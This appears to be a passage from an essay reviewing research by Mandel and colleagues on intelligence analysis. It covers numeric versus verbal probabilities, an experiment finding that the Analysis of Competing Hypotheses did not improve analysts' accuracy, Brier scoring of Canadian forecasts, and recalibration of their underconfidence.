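Mandel's opponents can point out that officials have long preferred words to numbers. After the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, agencies adopted policies for communicating probability, and Dhami and Mandel find that almost all the agencies chose standardised phrases. Some had tried numbers before. The Israelis experimented with them in 1975, American agencies did so in the same decade, and a Canadian unit later had analysts attach numbers to their forecasts.

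In the second chapter of the final report, UK Defence Intelligence describes how the group influenced the organisation. This is better evidence of practical influence than an award or a citation, although the organisation was writing in the group's own volume. The group's influence has not led Britain as a whole to replace words with numbers. The UK government's 2025 guidance keeps the Probability Yardstick, which it uses with a separate framework for rating analytic confidence to describe "different but related aspects of uncertainty".

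In Norway, researchers interviewed senior users of military intelligence, most of them admirals and generals, and held focus groups with analysts. Both groups generally found it hard to think about uncertainty in analytical terms, but they were receptive to suggestions for improving the existing framework. Agencies that decline to use numbers often cite the wishes of users like these. The users' openness in an interview doesn't mean they would use numbers well under pressure, and their difficulty with the concepts suggests that an agency would have to train users as well as analysts.

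## The recommendations to test analysts' methods and track forecasts

Agencies already train their analysts heavily, and much of the training is in structured analytic techniques. These techniques were at first optional. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq led to official reviews, and in 2004 the US Congress made the techniques compulsory. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

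In the opening chapter of the final report, Mandel and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, argue that agencies adopted the techniques because they seemed sensible, without checking that they worked. Most of the techniques are meant to curb overconfidence by making analysts doubt their favoured explanation. This helps overconfident analysts but makes the judgments of overly cautious ones worse. Mandel and Tetlock also criticise agencies for ignoring random inconsistency, in which analysts with the same evidence reach different answers for no good reason. Procedures with many subjective steps can increase this inconsistency.

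Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), replied that common sense justified the method without experiments. He was partly right, since considering more than one explanation is plainly useful. But ACH also has a rule for adding up evidence, and common sense can't show whether that rule tends to pick the right hypothesis.

In a 2017 review, Stephen Coulthart judged the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, reject that verdict because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and rarely measured accuracy. One of those studies found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, in non-analysts but not in analysts. Rather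 than cite research, practitioners more often told Mandel and Dhami that analysts had nothing to lose by using such techniques, and that an agency couldn't just do nothing.

### How ACH works

An analyst using ACH goes through eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, rate how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
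4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on how one reads a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future developments to watch for.

The fifth step is odd because the analyst ignores all the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. Suppose five reports rate 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. Only the negative ratings count, so B ranks higher with −1 against −2, although four of the reports fit A much better. Probability theory can easily give the opposite answer. If each of those four reports is twice as likely under A as under B, and the fifth is three times as likely under B, the evidence favours A by 16 to 3.

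Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misuse of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper pointed out that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can prove it. But intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report seldom refutes such a hypothesis. The ACH instructions also don't define "consistent", and analysts can follow them without considering how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

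Analysts can also apply the ratings differently. In another of the paper's examples, three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence are mildly inconsistent with A and three are more strongly inconsistent with B. They differ only in how strong an inconsistency must be before they rate it −2.

| Analyst's threshold for −2 | Total for A | Total for B | More likely hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −5 | −6 | A |
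| Middling | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| High | −5 | −3 | B |

(Mandel and colleagues swap the first and last conclusions in print, but the versions given here follow from the scoring rule.) The analysts hardly disagree about the evidence, yet they reach three different answers.

### The experiment

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British analysts who had signed up for intelligence training. On average, the analysts were 28 years old and had 14 months of experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take their ACH training before the task and use the method on it. The other half used whatever approach they liked and were trained afterwards.

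Analysts had to work out which of four tribes a detainee belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the invented region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. Analysts learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of them the detainee had. For example, the detainee was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The analysts gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe, and then the probability that the detainee was hostile (Acanda or Conda) or friendly (Bango or Dengo).

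Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities with new evidence, gives 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo, assuming the characteristics are independent within each tribe. The researchers treated these figures as the correct answers.

| Measure | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four tribe probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
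| Sum of hostile and friendly (should be 100%) | 95% | 98% |
| Average error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both groups did badly. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average, and using each tribe's share of the population as the estimate would have been off by only about 9.5 points. The sums far above 100% are an example of the unpacking effect, in which people give a category more total probability when it is split into parts. When there were only two options, hostile and friendly, the totals were close to 100%.

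ACH users were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this skill had almost no relation to the accuracy of their probabilities. In the comparison group, the analysts who judged the clues better also gave more accurate probabilities. Perhaps the scoring rule kept ACH users from applying what they had noticed, but the researchers hadn't predicted this result and want it replicated.

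Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that ACH didn't improve them. The differences in the tribe sums and the average error both favoured the comparison group, but neither was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

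Unlike the participants in this experiment, analysts working on real intelligence problems rarely get exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses and a guarantee that nobody is lying. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. But ACH might help analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed, which the experiment couldn't test because it supplied all four. The US government also values ACH for getting analysts' reasoning down on paper. Colleagues may find that useful even if the probabilities are no better, but the experiment didn't test this either.

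Later research hasn't supported the method either. Dhami et al. (2019) found from analysts' written work that those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and ACH may have increased inconsistency and error. They probably reanalyzed the same experiment, so this shouldn't count as an independent test. In a separate 2019 study, Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.

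### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried improving the analysts' probabilities after collecting them. They replaced each analyst's four numbers with the closest set that added up to 100%, which usually means subtracting the same amount from each number. They then averaged the adjusted numbers across analysts. The table shows this for two imaginary analysts.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Sum | Average error |
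|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 160% | 15 points |
| Second analyst | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 160% | 15 points |
| First, adjusted | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 100% | 8.5 points |
| Second, adjusted | 5% | 15% | 55% | 25% | 100% | 4.5 points |
| Average of the adjusted numbers | 10% | 20% | 45% | 25% | 100% | 3.5 points |
| Correct answer | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% | 100% | 0 |

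Averaging helps here because one analyst is too low on Conda and the other too high, so much of the error cancels out.

In the experiment, the adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and then averaging all 50 analysts' estimates cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging, which makes averaging practical for an agency with few specialists on a country.

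The 61% reduction in error overstates what the analysts collectively knew. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, because averages of random numbers approach 25% for each tribe, and that answer is only 13.5 points out. Averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it couldn't do for random numbers, so their answers did contain some shared information. Even so, the average of all 50 analysts' answers was barely more accurate than the population shares printed in the question.

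The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were closer to adding up to 100%, but this didn't make the average more accurate. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) later found support for this kind of weighting, but also found that it sometimes made the average less accurate.

### Ratings of sources and information

Judgments can become inconsistent before an analyst starts comparing hypotheses. Under the system NATO uses, a report gets a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its information. B2, for instance, means a usually reliable source and probably true information. An F or a 6 means the rater can't judge that quality.

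In a study in Annex D of the group's workshop proceedings, analysts agreed less on how to interpret such pairs when the two ratings were at different levels. An analyst who reads that a very reliable source has supplied improbable information has to decide which rating matters more, and colleagues may decide differently. Raters tend to avoid mismatched pairs in practice, which makes the problem rarer. But this also suggests that they let the source's reputation influence their rating of the information, when they are supposed to judge the two separately.

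Members of the group have continued this work. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is about mismatched ratings. In experiments for *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), 74 analysts and 175 non-experts rated how accurate, trustworthy, informative and useful information was.

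### Scoring Canadian forecasts

An agency has to track its forecasts to find out how accurate its reports are, because experiments with invented tribes can't measure that. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) tracked the forecasts of the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. From March 2005 to December 2011, the division's 15 analysts put numeric probabilities next to forecasts in internal drafts and removed the numbers from the finished reports. One draft gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

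Two outside experts judged whether the forecast events had happened. Each took a different set of forecasts, apart from 50 that both coded, on which they agreed 90% of the time. Many of the division's judgements never reached the final analysis:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numeric probability | 1,943 |
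| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 |

The first cut removed explanations of past or current events and forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Another 372 forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which the division thought too vague to translate into numbers. For 381 more, the outcome was unclear, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. The last 48 removed came from teams of analysts or lacked other data.

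Mandel and Barnes averaged the forecasts' Brier scores, which are squared errors. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance to five events, which all happen, and a 10% chance to five others, one of which happens. The 10% forecast for the event that happened scores 0.81 and the other nine forecasts score 0.01 each, so the average is 0.90 ÷ 10 = 0.09.

This average can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

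0.09 = 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.01

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event a probability equal to the overall frequency, here 60%. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. In the example, 100% of the events in one group happened and 20% in the other. Both rates are 40 points from the overall 60%, so discrimination is 0.4², or 0.16. Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The gap was 10 points in both groups, so miscalibration is 0.1², or 0.01.

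For the Canadian forecasts the figures were

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016.

The Canadian forecasts achieved 76% of the maximum possible discrimination, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. About 94% of the Canadian forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

The miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn to be cautious because they must defend their work to managers and sceptical readers. The underconfidence supports Mandel and Tetlock's criticism of the techniques, since a method that made these analysts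 more hesitant would probably have made their forecasts worse.

Excluding forecasts could have hidden poor performance, so Mandel and Barnes checked by giving unclear outcomes partial values, which raised the Brier score to 0.090. Treating "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good, but no one can calculate how the vague forecasts would have scored if analysts had written them clearly.

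In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the comparison with Tetlock's experts was fair. Those experts had often forecast five years ahead or more, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. Over half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. The coders rated difficulty after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. The best teams in the American forecasting tournament achieved similar scores over similar periods.

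These objections weaken the claim that Canadian analysts are exceptionally good, but they don't fully explain the underconfidence, which was worse on the harder questions. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that Brier scores don't weigh errors by their consequences, so an analyst whose only error was missing the start of a world war would have an excellent score.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could code 2,013 of these by translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy fell substantially if they assumed that readers interpreted the words in their own way. An agency that scores forecasts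 only by the meanings its analysts intended will therefore overestimate how accurate its reports are for readers.

### Correcting underconfidence

Once an agency knows that its forecasts are consistently too cautious, it can make them more extreme before sending them out. Mandel and Barnes did this with the formula

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

where *f* is the original forecast, *t* is the new one and *a* controls how far forecasts move away from 50%. The best value of *a* for the 2014 data was 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92%.

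The division's scale had only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes moved each result to the nearest one.

| Original | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

This correction reduced the typical gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose the correction and measured its effect on the same data. The table also turns every 90% forecast into a certainty, which would be hard to defend once such an event failed to happen, so a correction that stopped at 95% would be safer.

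Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the numbers from their study without first studying the agencies' own forecasts. They also note that regular readers may already have learned to treat a cautious agency's forecasts as stronger than they sound. If the agency then adjusted its forecasts without telling these readers, they would correct for the caution a second time.

### Whether agencies keep score

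Most agencies have never collected the data for such a correction. Their analysts seldom express probabilities as numbers, nobody routinely records outcomes, and managers may worry about what accuracy records would reveal. In 2021, a year after the final report recommended tracking forecasts, Mandel and Irwin wrote that most intelligence organisations still didn't do it.

The American intelligence community's classified prediction market is probably the nearest thing to a standing system for tracking forecasts. Analysts use it to forecast events and see the group's combined estimate. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions. In a journal commentary, Mandel (2019) was sceptical of both the result and the explanation that it came from the wisdom of crowds, although he had recommended that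 agencies look into combining forecasts. A market covers only the questions its organisers post, so an agency that runs one still has to score its written reports separately.
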